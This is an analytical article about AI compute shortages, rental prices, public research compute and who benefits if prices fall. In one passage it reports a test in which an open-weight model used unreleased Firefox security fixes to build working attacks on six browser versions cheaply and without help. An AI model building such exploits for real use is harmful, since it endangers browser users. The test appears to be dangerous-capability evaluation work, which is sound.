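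Safety researchers need chips to study how training changes a model, and they need access to the most capable models to find out what those models might do. A grant can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. Patel said in August that OpenAI had not even made its new Astra model widely available to its own staff.

Open-weight models fill part of the gap. Epoch AI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 a set of published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Without human help or internet access, the model used them to build attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. An outside group could therefore afford to demonstrate a serious danger, but only with a model some months behind the best, and the same method failed on Chrome.

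Public bodies have the money for a subscription but are often slow to commit it. Alderson advises organisations to sign contracts for a year or longer and to plan for many more users than their software engineers alone. A hospital or city council that must hold a tender and can spend only this year's budget will find that hard. It would be particularly disadvantaged against buyers who can sign in a week and pay in advance.

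### Whether cheaper models are enough

Most people who lose access to the best model will not miss it for long. Epoch AI estimates that the top open-weight model trails closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Someone who summarises reports or writes routine code can wait half a year for an open-weight model to catch up, and pay much less.

Those models need chips too, so if the labs bid rents up from $12.5 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, hosting an open-weight model would cost four times as much. But the price of a given level of ability has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. If that decline continues and comes from efficiency, a fourfold rise in rents would offset only six and a half months of the decline. Users of cheap models would then be about a year behind instead of half a year. The export rule could harm these users more if it slows down Chinese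 developers, who make so many of the cheap models.

A short lag still matters when the advantage comes from being ahead of competitors. A trading firm using last spring's model loses money to one using this week's. Mathematicians also compete to be first, because the first proof gets the credit. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

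In security, the lag affects both defenders and attackers. A small software project that can afford only an older model may miss flaws that an attacker with a frontier model can find. The Firefox test showed that the attacker may not need a frontier model. Harm to the public has been hard to detect so far. Epoch AI's polls in June and September found no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

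The same lag could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research, because six months might then bring as much progress as several years do now. Dwarkesh fears that governments could delay public releases by six months while labs keep using the new models internally, which would leave everyone else far behind.

### Public compute and other remedies

Governments have tried to reserve compute for researchers, mostly on a small scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Its total capacity is roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. By late 2025 India's government was offering companies and researchers about 38,000 chips at a subsidised rate of under $1 an hour.

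In 2023, a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in 2024. The full plan would have cost about $433 million a year, which is what Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2023 and now spends in four days.

The European Union's plan is larger. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. If every chip matched a GB200, the five together would provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, close to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By the time the gigafactories open, the frontier labs will have several times that much.

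Public programmes can be useful to a university without matching a frontier lab. A reserve of 1% of the world's compute would be about 530,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or nearly 100 times Isambard's capacity. At $2.35 an hour each, they would cost about $11 billion a year. But during a shortage, a government that rents chips for researchers takes them from other users and pushes up the rent. It adds to total supply only if it pays for capacity that nobody would otherwise have built.

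Nvidia's remedy is to guarantee a neocloud a minimum rent for six years, which persuades lenders to finance chips without a five-year tenant. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the guarantee is $3.68 an hour in the first year and the market rent is $6.75. The neocloud pays Nvidia 40% of the $3.07 difference and keeps $5.52 an hour. In return, it can rent to start-ups for a year or less.

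This addresses the cause of the start-ups' exclusion, and Nvidia's current work with smaller clouds is larger than most public programmes. The 600 megawatts it is helping to open could power almost 290,000 GB300s. But Nvidia wants other customers because the hyperscalers are designing their own chips, and the guarantee covers only companies that buy from Nvidia. It also does little for a university that can't afford the market rent.

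### Who gains if prices fall

If rents fell, tenants on short leases and buyers who waited would gain first. If the rent for an H100 fell from $2.35 an hour back to $1.70, a fixed research grant would buy 38% more chip-hours. SpaceX's price cut in November has already helped small companies by removing most of the premium they paid over large tenants.

Companies that prepaid would be at a disadvantage to rivals that waited. A start-up that took 500 Blackwell chips for a year at $15 an hour owes $65.7 million. A rival that waited and paid $11 owes $48.2 million for the same capacity, and can spend the difference on staff or lower prices. The companies that most needed chips during the shortage are the most likely to have accepted the higher price.

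Owners with short leases and large debts are also at risk. Parekh notes that SpaceX's stock-market listing in June relied on rent from Anthropic and Google, and expects investors to worry about Nvidia, AMD and the memory makers if those payments shrink. If weak neoclouds had to sell to richer companies, ownership could become more concentrated even as access became cheaper.

Lower rental prices for compute would not help a Chinese lab that can't get a licence. Outsiders would also still have no access to a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Cheaper chips might even encourage a lab to run more of its own research before selling capacity.
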